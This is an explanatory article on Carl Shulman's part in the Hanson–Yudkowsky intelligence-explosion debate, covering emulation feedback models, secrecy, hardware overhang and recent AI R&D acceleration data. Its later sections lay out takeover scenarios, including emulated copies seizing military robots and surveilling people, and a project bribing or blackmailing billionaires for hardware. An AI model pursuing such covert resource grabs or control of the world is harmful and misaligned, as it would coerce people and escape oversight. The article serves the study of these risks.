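# Carl Shulman's arguments in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on intelligence explosion, 2008–2011

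## The 2008 debate and Shulman's part in it

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about what would happen once machines could do the work of human minds. Yudkowsky thought there was a serious chance that a single machine would improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world could not keep up. Hanson thought this very unlikely, and expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole world economy, as farming and industry had done, without giving control of the world to whoever developed it first. Carl Shulman joined the debate with two guest posts and a string of comments. He argued that copying human brains into software, the technology Hanson thought most likely to arrive first, could lead to something close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

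Hanson and Yudkowsky had already traded posts on the subject in June 2008, and on 29 June 2011 they debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where Yudkowsky worked, collected the posts in a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The book also contains a transcript of the 2011 event, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. The only comments MIRI reprinted from under the posts were some of those by the book's contributors, who included the economist James Miller. At least one printed date looks wrong, because Hanson's "AI Go Foom" is dated 10 November but quotes a post of 18 November.

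Hanson was an associate professor at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had also spent nine years researching AI, Bayesian statistics and hypertext publishing at Lockheed and NASA, according to the moderator of a talk he gave on emulations. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2008. Shulman was about 26. According to the EA Forum's *Carl Shulman* page, he had a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended law school at New York University, and worked at a law firm and a hedge fund. In the years after the debate he was a research fellow at the same institute as Yudkowsky.

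### Speed and concentration

A brain emulation, or "em", is software that copies the working of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, making one would require scanning a brain in great detail, turning the scans into a working model, and having enough hardware to run it. The 2008 posts also call ems "bots" and "uploads".

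The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion". He pointed out that a machine smarter than its makers would also be better than they were at designing machines, so it could build a smarter machine, which could do the same in turn. The debaters called this "foom". The process need not involve AI in the usual sense. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky gave the example of people using brain-computer interfaces to design the next generation of interfaces. Emulated researchers who improve emulation would be another example.

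An intelligence explosion is called a hard takeoff if machines go from roughly human ability to vastly greater ability too fast for the rest of the world to respond, and a soft takeoff if the world has time to adapt. The gains are local if they stay with one project or state, and distributed if they spread through the world economy. The most extreme local outcome is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can overcome any challenge to it.

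Hanson expected rapid growth but denied that one party would own the result. In June 2008 he estimated, from the timing of earlier jumps in growth, that the next one would take a few years at most and would leave an economy that doubled every week to month. Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December that most critics of his scenario objected to the word "fast", whereas Hanson objected to the word "local". In a 2013 post at Econlib, Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson on the ground that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come in a "gradual and decentralized manner", though Hanson's own forecast was hardly gradual.

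The Jane Street motion was therefore only about concentration of control, namely whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. The audience vote went from 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate to 33 to 32 for Hanson after it, with many more people undecided at the end. Hanson gave the result little weight because, in his experience, contrarians usually win such votes.

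Speed does affect concentration, though. When a member of that audience pressed the point, both men agreed that a faster jump makes a local outcome more likely if all the other speeds stay the same. That proviso, which was Hanson's, matters because a lead has to be measured against everyone else's pace. He said that a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month.

### Yudkowsky's machine and Hanson's economy

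In "Setting the Stage", his post of 18 November, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, it could come through hand-written code or emulation, and somebody ought to be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over the route. Hanson expected emulation first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured code. They differed most over the chance that one hand-coded system would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave it less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to give it more than 10%.

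Yudkowsky argued that natural selection built human brains, and human brains built science and technology, but the technology has hardly changed the brain's design. An AI that could rewrite its own code, by contrast, would be improving the same system that makes the improvements. He illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total paid out grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, the growth rate is proportional to what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so the total grows exponentially, *y* = *e*<sup>*mt*</sup>.

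He did not think equations of this sort could accurately describe a self-improving AI, and he allowed that the loop might die out, as when a compiler that optimises its own code gets one boost in speed and then stops improving. He claimed that the curve would be either nearly flat or explosive, with little in between, and that the explosive case would take weeks or hours.

He used human evolution to argue that diminishing returns were not a barrier. Our brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and selection did not slow down between the earlier hominids and us. This is fair evidence that better brain designs did not become harder to find up to the human level. Applying the evidence beyond that level is extrapolation, and most of the dispute is about what happens there.

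Hanson thought economists already had better tools for the question. He identified the arrivals of humans, farming and industry as three events in human history comparable to what Yudkowsky described. Growth sped up enormously each time, but the winners' share shrank. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Early farmers partly displaced their neighbours, and partly their neighbours copied them. Britain led in industry but never came close to owning the world. Hanson attributed the shrinking share to leakage, since people copy one another's innovations all the time, whereas chimpanzees could not copy human innovations across the species barrier.

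He added that most progress consists of many small improvements made by a large community of builders and users, so no single insight lets a team advance very far. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

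Three transitions are a small sample for a trend, and by February 2013 Hanson described their lesson as a useful but weak starting estimate. In his July 2011 summary, he wrote that the crux was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If only a few big ones remain, a team that finds one could use it to find the next before anyone else caught up, but no team would get far ahead if there are thousands of little ones.

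### "Emulations Go Foom"

In "Emulations Go Foom", posted on 22 November 2008, Hanson set out the scenario he said he understood best, in which emulation arrives and no other form of machine intelligence does. He began with investors' incentives, arguing that an emulation would be of little direct use if it cost more to run than any human wage, after allowing for its speed. Exclusive rights to one that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. An attempt with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but he thought nobody able to direct that much money would believe in it. Once such an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try.

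In Hanson's scenario, most of the projects fail within a decade, but one eventually produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative. By then a lot of money is going into the race, and Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The argument depends heavily on that estimate, which rests on little besides his sense that there are few technical options.

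The leader's main task is now to make its em cheaper. Engineers try shortcuts and check after each one that the em stays sane. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and further savings to get hard quickly, with most of the gain from many small improvements and a few key insights. When an em costs far less than the wages of some profession whose members are available to scan, some project starts to sell. Selling risks leaks, but the revenue is too great to resist. Even then, regulators, customers and workplaces may need months or years to adjust. Different teams may be the first to build a faithful emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to reach really low costs.

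In Hanson's scenario, the leader gets extremely rich, and its country may come to dominate as Britain once did, but nobody takes over the world. Faster ems work on better emulation software and computer chips, and the whole economy, now made up mostly of ems and their owners, settles into a much higher rate of growth. Hanson added that little of this depended on whether the ems were slaves, debtors or free minds who rented their hardware.

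Two of Hanson's expectations are in tension. If the new economy doubled every month, a one-year lead in it would amount to twelve doublings, a factor of about four thousand. He could reply that the leader gains its year in the old, slow economy, and that growth takes off only when ems are cheap and widely sold, by which time others have caught up, but this reply holds only if the leader sells early.

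### Shulman between the two

Hanson had claimed that no leader could take over the world "in the absence of a strong world government or a powerful cartel". Shulman quoted that sentence in his first comment under the post and challenged the condition. He wrote that a project that copies a few well-chosen, like-minded experts gets a ready-made cartel, with millions of members who begin with exactly the same aims. The e-book prints eight of his comments under this post.

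His first guest post followed the same day. He quoted Hanson's own passages on cost-cutting and on the moment of sale, accepted them, and asked what a project would do once its own ems became cheaper than human engineers. He answered that it would put them to work on emulation, and that with enough hardware each improvement would help produce the next. He thought that a government would probably seize such a project, that the state in charge could end up as a singleton, and that careful selection and testing could keep the copies loyal along the way. This scenario is a hard, local takeoff that doesn't require the self-taught program in a basement that Hanson found so implausible. It also doesn't depend on a better design, as Yudkowsky's does, because Shulman's project can win with ordinary human minds if it has enough of them running fast enough.

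He kept working on these questions after the debate moved on. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* gives the dates of his posts, papers and talks. Those up to 2011 that concern machine intelligence are these:

| Date | Title | Co-authors | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2008 | "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" | none | Overcoming Bias |
| 23 November 2008 | "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" | none | Overcoming Bias |
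| 2009 | "Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence" | Henrik Jonsson, Nick Tarleton | AP-CAP conference |
| 2009 | "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence" | Henrik Jonsson, Nick Tarleton | AP-CAP conference |
| July 2009 | "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" | none | ECAP conference |
| 2010 | "Omohundro's 'Basic AI Drives' and Catastrophic Risks" | none | MIRI |
| 2010 | "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity" | Anders Sandberg | ECAP conference |
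| 2010 | "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence" | Joshua Fox | ECAP conference |
| 2010 | "Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms" | none | MIRI |
| 2010 | "Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence" | Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and three others | MIRI |
| August 2011 | "Whole Brain Emulation as a Platform for Creating Safe AGI" (talk) | Anna Salamon | AGI-11 conference |

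Yudkowsky wrote under Hanson's post that "Carl Shulman has said much of what needed saying." At Jane Street in 2011, he was still citing an analysis he attributed to Shulman of how a small advantage in the speed of ems would affect a market. But he did not regard emulation as a kind of AI, and in his reply he placed ems in the "modified-human family." He argued that they would resent exploitation, that they might all slowly go mad in the same way, and that their brains would be very hard to modify without superhuman intelligence. He thought Hanson's scenario, taken alone, was more of the same at a higher speed rather than an intelligence explosion.

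He also doubted that engineers could make an emulation thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it worked. If they could do that and keep the em sane, he argued, they could also make it smarter, and Hanson's picture of humans living peacefully off their ems would not last. The same doubt applies to Shulman's argument, because he had adopted Hanson's assumption that early savings would be easy. Hanson answered that he meant savings relative to a first emulation, which would probably include far more detail than it needed.

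## How fast emulated researchers could improve emulation

Shulman's first guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, considers a billion-dollar emulation project that might employ thousands of scientists and engineers, some much better than others. They learn a lot about their own design while building a working prototype. Further progress takes more people with that knowledge, who are scarce until an em costs less to run than it can earn. The project can then run another copy of one of its own engineers, who already knows the design, for less than it would pay an outsider. If the em needs to learn another field, the project can run it at high speed while it studies and then duplicate it. After that, progress depends on how much hardware the project has rather than on how many experts it can hire.

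Shulman thought a government could find the hardware to run many millions of copies at normal human speed. Until then, only thousands of people, many less able than those the project would choose to copy, had been making good progress. He concluded that millions of better researchers ought to multiply the efficiency of emulation, even with diminishing returns, and that this gain would in turn multiply the workforce. Running that many copies would require a very large computing industry, though. If the hardware for one copy rented for $100,000 a year, the hardware for a million would rent for $100 billion a year.

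### Shulman's model

He described the loop with three quantities:

- *s*, the stock of knowledge, is the number of standardised researcher-years that have gone into improving emulation.
- *h*, the hardware base, is the amount of computing hardware the project can use.
- *e*, the efficiency level, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

With hardware *h* and efficiency *e*, the project has *h* × *e* researchers at work, so its knowledge *s* grows at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *h*·*e*(*s*). Efficiency depends on knowledge, and Shulman treated hardware as fixed in the short run. He did not choose a formula for *e*(*s*), and a commenter who was unsure how to interpret the passage asked for equations.

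A simple choice is *e* = *c*·*s*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *c* is a constant and *a* measures the returns to research. Doubling the stock of knowledge multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*a*</sup>. If *a* is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *a* equals 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If *a* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and efficiency in the formula becomes infinite on a finite date. In practice, growth would accelerate until it hit some limit outside the formula.

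Shulman claimed that steady doubling would need "a very specific function of s", and a different one for each amount of hardware. He expected improvement to slow to a crawl with much less hardware and to explode immediately with ten times more. He was right that hardware changes how long improvement takes, but under the formula it does not change the shape of the curve. Hardware multiplies the speed of the whole process, so a project with ten times as much passes through the same curve in a tenth of the time. If efficiency had doubled every year before, it would now double about every five weeks. That would look like an explosion to anyone outside, but the time between doublings would not shrink.

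His post has no term for knowledge that goes out of date, but he could defend the stronger claim by adding one. With *a* = 1 and a fraction *δ* of the knowledge lost each year, growth is d*s*/d*t* = (*hc* − *δ*)*s*. This gives a real threshold in the amount of hardware, below which *s* declines and above which it grows exponentially.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the starting workforce matters. Suppose 2,000 people have worked for five years, so *s* = 10,000, and the hardware stays fixed once ems take over.

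| Emulated researchers at the start | *a* | First doubling of *e* | Second doubling of *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 7 days | 15 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1.1 days | 0.8 days (infinite within 4 days) |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 10 years | 20 years |

With a million ems and *a* = 0.5, growth is slowing in the mathematical sense, yet after one year the same hardware runs 51 million researchers. A project that starts with 2,000 ems runs 2,200 after a year. So moderately diminishing returns would not prevent a very fast start if the project has the hardware. A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a LessWrong repost for discussion, objected that hardware is not fixed, because a project can rent computing by the hour. This helps Shulman's argument if the ems earn enough to pay the rent, because *h* then rises along with *e*.

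A later LessWrong post, *Why AI may not foom*, uses similar arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. It assumes an AI that is as capable as all the world's AI researchers together and starts with 80 years of their research done. The AI adds one more year's worth each year, so its software improves by 1/80 a year. The post gives a doubling time of about 58 years, although 1/80 works out at nearer 55. The AI in the post matches the existing research community, whereas Shulman's project outnumbers it many times over, and this difference in starting ratio explains most of the gap between decades and days.

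In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared the possibilities to a nuclear pile in which each fission sets off an average of *k* others. He called *k* below 1 a fizzle, *k* just above 1 a combustion, and *k* far above 1 an explosion. These cases roughly match low, middling and high values of *a*. However, a pile with *k* below 1 goes out, while Shulman's ems keep working and improving their software even when returns are poor.

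### Diminishing returns and slow experiments

If the easy savings soon run out, as Hanson expected, *a* starts high and then falls, but the early burst could still be large. With a million ems and *a* = 1, a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or 25 days.

But the project may not have a thousandfold gain ahead of it. Hanson included the easy savings available after the first, wasteful emulation, and the project may have made most of those savings before an em costs less than an engineer, which is when Shulman's loop starts. In his summary, Shulman argued that human researchers bring the cost down to that level by making progress, so they will still be making progress when they get there. This is a good answer if better software brought the cost down, but if cheaper chips did, the em could become affordable years after the software had stopped improving much.

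The model also assumes that a thousand people working for a year learn as much as one person working for a thousand years. Large teams duplicate work and wait for one another. If, for illustration, output grew only with the square root of the workforce, 500 times as many researchers would together make progress about 22 times as fast. Shulman could avoid part of this problem by assuming fewer ems running at higher speed, since a single em running a thousand times as fast as a human does a thousand years of consecutive thinking in a year.

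Thinking faster doesn't speed up experiments, however. To find out whether a cheaper em stays sane, the project has to run it, which uses hardware that could otherwise run researchers. To an em thinking a thousand times faster than a human, a one-hour computation would also feel like a wait of about six weeks. *Why AI may not foom* makes the general point with a programmer who spends 5% of the day reading through code. A perfect tool for it makes the programmer only about 5% faster, because everything else takes just as long. The same post cites research on compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. Three decades of work up to 2001 made typical programs run only 3.3 to 8.1 times faster, so *a* can be low even in a field where people write software to improve software.

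### From emulations to hand-written AI

Shulman expected ems to work on hand-coded AI as well as emulation. Hanson had written that his own experience in AI led him to expect the deeper problems of redesigning minds to be very hard. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman asked when hand-coded AI would come into the picture. He imagined an em that studies the relevant work for a hundred subjective years in eight hours of ordinary time, then splits into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a human. He thought they would probably write a superhuman AI within a month. They could also experiment on working emulations to learn exactly how human minds work.

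That month would amount to about 83 million researcher-years, or 83 consecutive years for each copy. Hanson did not address the calculation, which lay outside his emulation-only scenario. He told the commenters that other scenarios would need other posts.

The hardware requirement is the weak point. If a thousandfold speed takes a thousand times the hardware, a million such copies use as much as a billion ems at normal speed. A project that starts with a million normal-speed ems therefore needs a thousandfold gain in efficiency first. With the invented numbers above, the gain takes under 4 days if *a* = 2 and 25 days if *a* = 1, but 20 years if *a* = 0.5, unless the project gets more hardware. A fast start does not require high returns to research, but this further step probably does. It also requires that large amounts of thought produce large advances in AI design, unlike in Yudkowsky's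 fizzle case, where millions of von Neumanns get only logarithmically more done than one.

If the step succeeds, it answers Yudkowsky's objection that ems are only people running on different hardware. Emulation would then be a route to the kind of redesigned mind he had been thinking of.

### Hardware overhang

In October 2010, Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk in Munich, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, about what happens if software rather than hardware holds AI back. Sandberg summarised it the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), and promised a full paper. An eight-page paper with the same title as the talk (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) appears in the conference proceedings. Both the post and the paper start from several AI researchers' argument that computing power equal to a human brain will soon be cheap and that human-level AI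 will follow within a few decades. The argument places human-level AI before 2060 in the paper and an intelligence explosion by 2070 in the blog post.

Critics usually attack the assumption that cheap hardware will soon lead to the right software, and the talk reviewed the evidence on it. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. One explanation is that AI depends on rare insights that have to come one after another. In Sandberg's example, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't accomplish more than 1,000 people working for ten years.

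The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whether hardware or software is the last ingredient of human-level AI to arrive. If hardware is last, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its makers can afford. They can't run many copies, so the explosion at first goes no faster than hardware improves. If software is last, hardware will already have improved past the necessary level, and the makers can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. This spare capacity is called a hardware overhang. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that an early intelligence explosion would probably be gradual and a late one sudden. Sandberg thought a sudden explosion more dangerous because it would leave little time to make the AIs docile and would reward developers who cut corners on safety.

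Sandberg added that the same reasoning applies to emulation if neuroscience turns out to be the last obstacle. In the table above, starting with a million ems rather than 2,000 reflects a larger overhang. But Shulman's 2008 argument is weaker if software came late because insights have to come in sequence. The ems would then face the same obstacle, and a million parallel copies would help less than the model implies. Very fast copies would help more, except where they had to wait for experiments.

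### Language models and the returns to AI research

The systems that speed up AI research today are language models, not emulations. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already extended the argument to any AI programs that could replace people in almost every field, including AI research.

The closest modern counterpart to Shulman's model is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. Forethought held hardware constant and asked what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. It compared how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. If software improves faster than effort grows, *a* in Shulman's notation is above 1, and Forethought concluded that this was likely.

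The measurements behind that conclusion vary a lot. For language models, Forethought settled on an efficiency doubling time of about six months, between estimates of eight months for training and about four for running costs. Efficiency in image recognition took 15 or 16 months to double. One survey of algorithms in general found that nearly half of the classes had hardly improved over several decades.

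According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's critique, Bostrom claimed that roughly constant design effort had doubled hardware capacity every 18 months, but the effort had in fact been growing. An estimate that ignores this growth overstates *a*.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by one of Forethought's authors, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A reader commenting on LessWrong worried that the formal presentation would make crude guesses look like evidence. The worry is reasonable, because a small error in *a* can turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

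Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, also takes up the objection about experiments and counts it among the strongest. The objection is that if progress needs experiments that use a lot of computing, extra researchers eventually make no difference without extra hardware. The response in Forethought's main report is that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training in the past and could keep doing so. This response works only if the computing needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as the supply of researchers rises. Past trends can't settle whether it would, since hardware was growing too.

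A project can copy an em and run it on more efficient software without retraining it, whereas a new generation of language model can take months to train. But training takes far more computing than running one copy, so the developer of a new model already owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. Shulman and Sandberg's point that an early AI would leave little hardware to spare therefore applies poorly to language models. An em would start with all the skills of the engineer it was copied from, while a language model takes over research one task at a time, and people still do the rest. Shulman's *e* measures only how many researchers the hardware can run, whereas newer language models are also more capable.

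The best direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying performance data, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

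The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure, based on tests of public models.

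METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's figures support Shulman's claim that machines can add substantially to the research that improves them. The figures do not give a value for *a*, because a laboratory could also double its pace once by adding staff. To estimate *a*, METR would need to know how much the effective research effort had grown and whether each round of improvement was bringing the next one sooner.

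## Whether one project or state could pull ahead of the rest

Even a very fast intelligence explosion could leave the world's powers roughly equal if the knowledge behind it spread quickly enough. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected leaks to keep every lead short, as they had in farming and industry. Shulman thought a project staffed by copies of a few people would leak less than earlier ones and could do far more with a short lead.

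Shulman began by arguing that cartels usually fail because each member gains by cheating the others, a problem that worsens as more members join. But workers copied from one saved emulation, or template, would start with the same aims however many there were. In the commercial version of his scenario, the copies buy up hardware in several countries and make themselves about ten times cheaper to run. They then lobby and strike deals with governments, and acquire robots and human helpers to act for them in the physical world.

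In Shulman's other version, a leading state with much of the world's computing hardware runs the project. It scans only people chosen for ability and loyalty. Some of the copies take over military robots and watch the human population, while others do research at a thousand or a million times human speed. The copies build new infrastructure within days and then extend their control over the rest of the planet.

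The last step is the least supported. Shulman wrote that a foreign attack on this state would mean nuclear war, "as it would today". But a nuclear power that expects to lose its weapons within weeks has more reason to threaten war than it does today, so the state would have to finish before its rivals understood what was happening.

Hanson also doubted that the cartel would hold. He expected a profit-seeking project to scan people who would stay sane as ems and could earn high wages, and he saw no reason for them to be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman answered that profit would not be the only consideration in choosing whom to scan, and that testing the ems and regularly resetting them to saved copies would keep the group together.

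### Secrets and lead times

Shulman's argument required secrets to last only a short time. Companies such as Google and the hedge fund Renaissance keep some secrets for months, he wrote, and armies keep theirs for much longer when their members believe in the cause. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, whereas counterintelligence against the Nazis worked better. A project that chose staff for their convictions and then copied those people would avoid leaks from sympathisers. Hanson replied that he had never said secrets were impossible, only that human projects leak far more to one another than early humans leaked to chimpanzees.

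Shulman and Armstrong later used nuclear history to estimate how long a lead might last. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to follow the United States even with extensive espionage, and Britain took seven although it had taken part in the Manhattan Project. Shulman and Armstrong argued that if an intelligence explosion sped up research enough, a rival only months behind could be many generations of technology behind. They thought a lead of many generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear rival.

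The same comparison came up on LessWrong after the Jane Street debate, in the discussion thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011). One commenter reported Hanson's view that the Manhattan Project was a wartime anomaly and that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers had soon failed. The commenter replied that four years would be a very long time for emulation or human-level AI, but granted that software is easier to steal than a bomb. That difference is serious, because the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium after spies stole bomb designs, whereas a stolen em could start work as soon as the thief had hardware for it.

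How much a lead is worth also depends on the returns to research. In the invented example of a million ems with moderately diminishing returns (*a* = 0.5), suppose a rival starts three months later with the same hardware and starting knowledge. The leader's software is 13.5 times as efficient as the rival's at that point, but only 1.3 times as efficient nine months later. With *a* = 1, the ratio never shrinks. So if returns diminish, growth alone won't keep the leader ahead. It must use its brief period of great superiority to do something decisive, such as disarming its rivals or cutting off their hardware.

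### The dispute over opportunity cost

Hanson first replied that *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* "represents a basic economic confusion". He argued that wealth does not in itself make anyone better at finding new wealth. The maker of the first cheap emulations could invest its profits in research, but so could anyone else with money.

Yudkowsky answered that the leader would use its ems as researchers, so whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by using a thing one way instead of another. While an em works in the leader's laboratory, the leader can't rent it to a customer, and the lost rent is part of what the research costs. Yudkowsky did not see the connection, and wrote that the leader gets its ems "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage snowballs.

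Which of them is right depends on whether the leader could otherwise rent out its ems. Suppose an em costs $10,000 a year to run and would rent for $100,000. A rival without the design has to pay $100,000 for a year of equally good research, so $1 billion buys it 10,000 researcher-years. If the leader could have rented out each of its ems for $100,000, using them for its own research costs it as much as the rival pays, as Hanson said. If it had no other use for them, $1 billion buys the leader 100,000 researcher-years.

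The leader gives up the full $100,000 in rent by using an em for research only if it could have rented out that em without lowering the price or losing the secret. Suppose it already rents out 10,000 ems, and adding 1,000 would push the price down to $95,000. Its income would rise from $1 billion to $1.045 billion, or $45,000 for each em added. Keeping those ems for research would therefore cost $45,000 each in lost rent, and a billion dollars would buy about 22,000 researcher-years. Hardware must also be scarce. Otherwise the leader can keep its customers and run extra ems for research at $10,000 each.

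Shulman replied that he knew the standard economics and was talking about the only project that knew how to make an em cheaply enough to replace a worker. That knowledge, he argued, would give the project a vastly higher return on research spending than anyone else could get. Because intellectual property is insecure, the project would lose control of the design if it sold the technology, and competition would drive down its profits. A firm that cared only about money would therefore do well to improve its ems for a while before selling.

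Hanson answered that firms would form large cooperatives if buying from themselves at cost were such an advantage, but that conglomerates usually become more efficient when broken up. This is a good argument about ordinary goods, which a firm can also buy from outsiders, but it is weaker when outsiders can't buy the good.

Yudkowsky had meanwhile pointed out that many software companies keep their source code private and sell services. This helps Shulman less than it seems to, because a leader that can safely rent out its ems' work from its own servers loses more rent for each em it keeps for research, which partly restores Hanson's objection. But the leader can refuse to rent researchers to its rivals.

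James Miller then disputed that cheaper research would give the leader a lasting lead. He accepted that a dollar would do more for the leader than for a rival with an inferior design. But if investors expected the rival to make a profit in the long run, the rival could raise all the money it wanted, so the leader would have no financial advantage. In the example, the rival would borrow up to $10 billion to match the leader's $1 billion. Shulman answered that lenders must believe they will be repaid, and that the borrower must be able to approach them without the government seizing the project. A firm that borrowed for an intelligence explosion could offer absurdly high interest, but no court could make it pay if it succeeded.

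That answer is a problem for the leader's fundraising as well as the rival's. Miller's argument has a different weakness, which is that raising money takes time. Investors need to learn about the race and decide that the second-place project can still win. Money also can't buy the missing design if nobody will sell it. Credit arrives too late if the explosion takes weeks, but Miller is probably right if it takes years.

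### Hardware and nationalisation

The project in Shulman's scenario needs a great deal of hardware, and *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes several ways a private firm could get it. Fast ems could produce music, games and books for sale online under an existing company's name, without anyone needing to know who had made them. The project could also anonymously approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, prove its success by writing complex original text on demand, and persuade, bribe or blackmail them into lending it computers.

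These schemes are hard to reconcile with the scale of the plan. A million ems at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion a year, and a firm that earned or borrowed that much would attract attention. Shulman himself called it absurd to suppose that governments would leave the firm alone once they knew what it had. He thought they would be more likely to allow private ownership of nuclear missiles, and that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would probably nationalise the firm. Ems would push wages below what humans need to live on, upset the military balance, and force democracies either to deny ems the vote or to hand them power.

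The Center on Long-Term Risk, citing Shulman's 2009 paper on arms control, lists ways private AI research could escape nationalisation. The takeoff might come before anyone noticed, or the developers might stay hidden for long enough. Neither fits emulation well. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, his guest post in the 2008 debate, Miller argued that the first emulation, or em, would probably be slow and wildly expensive, and that somebody would build it for prestige. Everyone would then expect better hardware to make ems cheap eventually, and Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions on the race, years before ems came to dominate the economy.

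Another objection that Hanson often made does not apply to a state project. In *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), he described the typical local explosion as the work of one AI and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. A great power starts with a large share of the world's computers and researchers. The LessWrong commenter who compared emulation with the bomb also made this point, and added that Hanson's separate answer was that governments would be too stupid to notice the technology in time. Miller's years of warning make that less likely.

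But every government would get the same warning. Nationalisation would take private firms out of the contest and leave states competing with each other, and Shulman still has to show that one state would be far enough ahead.

### Expecting war

The argument under Hanson's post became heated over what such a leader would do. Hanson took Shulman to mean that a leading power would find it in its interest to kill everyone else. He wrote that Shulman's comments "sound like crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them plausible, to which Miller replied, "Yes."

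Shulman said that Hanson had misread him. He had been answering Hanson's claim that self-interest would restrain the powerful. He argued that rulers have selfish reasons not to destroy people they can trade with or tax, but that those reasons disappear when human labour is worth less than the cost of keeping a human alive, though altruistic reasons would remain. He expected most leaders to plan at first only to disarm others and consolidate power, and to kill only to stop someone else from developing the same capability.

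Hanson then wrote a parody of a speech calling for total war and said that Shulman was reasoning in the same way. He argued that war was rare and becoming rarer, and that people who thought it unlikely would choose differently. Miller answered that war is rare because it seldom pays, citing the Yanomamö of Brazil, among whom, he said, more than a third of men die in warfare. Shulman denied thinking that peace was impossible. He claimed that states with no material interest in peace tend to be less peaceful, and that states that can safely disarm all others tend to do so.

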